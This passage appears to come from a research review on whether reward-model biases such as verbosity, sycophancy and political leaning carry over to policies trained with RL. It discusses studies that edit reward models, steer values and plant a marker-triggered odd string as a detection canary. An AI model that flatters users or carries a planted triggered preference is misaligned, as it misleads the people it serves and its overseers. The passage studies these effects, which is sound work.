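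None of this affects best-of-N sampling, where only the order of scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. That could explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based models did well at selection and badly in PPO, but their paper doesn't report the variances needed to test this explanation.

### Whether a particular bias reaches the policy

General quality is a poor guide to particular preferences. The nine reward models that led to nearly equal PPO results could still have given their policies different political leanings or tendencies to flatter, which the tests did not measure. To show that a bias reaches the policy, researchers have to train policies on the reward and measure the bias in them. Such experiments seem to be rare.

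The closest study is *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which edits only a reward model's head to weaken its dependence on features such as length and sycophancy. Liu, Miao and colleagues edited a reward model based on Mistral 7B, then trained two policies with the original and two with the edited version. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' responses to 100 held-out prompts.

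| Policy | Reward model | Average words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None (before training) | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

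Training on the original reward model made both policies wordier, and training on the edited one reversed most or all of the increase. Since the two reward models differ only in the head, this is good evidence that the bias caused the change. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. If the figures are shares of 100 responses, the differences are four responses for Qwen and eight for Llama.

Training on the same reward model added 57 words to Qwen's average response but only 17 to Llama's, so an audit of the reward model alone couldn't have predicted the size of the effect. The change in the reward model's accuracy couldn't have predicted it either, because editing it raised accuracy from 20% to 56% on a test where style conflicts with human preference, a much larger change than any in the policies.

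A language model can pick up values as well as style from the reward used to train it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from separate criteria based on the document Anthropic publishes to describe how Claude should behave. They raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and fine-tuned three language models on the responses that then scored highest. All three became more conservative, including on political topics left out of training. The conditions favoured this result, though, because the researchers generated candidate responses that varied in the behaviours they wanted to change. They also set the political preference deliberately, so the experiment does not show how strongly a typical reward model's accidental preferences would affect a language model.

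*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) planted an arbitrary preference to test whether outsiders could detect that a developer had trained on private documents. In 1% of the training examples, a document contained a marker, and the feedback favoured answers that included an odd sequence, such as a string of random capital letters. For question answering, the reward model scored answers with the sequence 0.48 points higher when the marker was present. After reinforcement learning, the marker raised the language model's log-probability of the sequence by only 0.08. For meeting summaries, the figures were 0.53 and 0.12.

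Chen and colleagues divide the second figure by the first and conclude that about 17 to 23% of the signal reached the policy, but the ratio isn't a share, because one figure is a log-probability and the other a reward. The formula for the optimal policy gives a better comparison. With a penalty weight of 0.04, the larger of the two they list, a reward difference of 0.48 would raise the log-probability by about 12, leaving aside the normalising term. The actual change was less than 1% of that. A penalty this small would have allowed a far larger effect, though they describe the weakening as consistent with it. Short training and the rarity of the sequence are more likely causes, and Chen and colleagues note that training can't reinforce something the policy almost never produces.

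Results also varied between training runs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without the documents, the test detected 67% of the 50 question-answering policies trained with them. Someone who trained a single policy on a biased reward model could easily find no bias because of this variation.

### Forecasting the effect before training

An auditor who has the starting policy can check part of the inference with little effort by sampling many responses to each prompt, labeling which ones have X, and scoring them all. This shows how often X occurs in the policy's own responses and whether the reward model prefers it there. Shapira and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting responses predicted whether sycophancy increased or decreased.

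For best-of-N sampling, the auditor can select the highest-scoring responses and count how many have X. To estimate the optimum under a penalty, the auditor can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and calculate the weighted share with X. This works poorly when β is small. If one response scores 1 point above all the others and β is 0.05, it outweighs 1,000 others combined by a factor of about 500,000, so the forecast depends on a single sample.

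Inherited values could become stronger when the policy and reward model come from the same model family. Suppose a Llama policy recommends independence over relationships three times as often as the reverse, and a Llama-based reward model scores independence 0.5 points higher. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy recommends independence 89% of the time, up from 75%. A Gemma-based reward model that scores relationships 0.5 points higher would instead lower it to 52%. If developers choose reward models from the policy's own family to get better results from PPO, they may also be choosing the ones most likely to reinforce the policy's existing preferences.

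A rise in reward during training wouldn't show this. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model biased towards its own base model's style may score a related policy too highly, whatever the quality of its output. Someone has to measure the values in the policy's responses separately.

Razin and colleagues have already done much of the experiment needed to test whether the love and freedom contrast between GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B carries over to policies trained on them. These were two of the four public reward models they used to train policies, and they measured how much ArmoRM's score for the policies improved. Completing the test would mean repeating those runs with their published code and counting how often each policy recommends independence or relationships before and after training.
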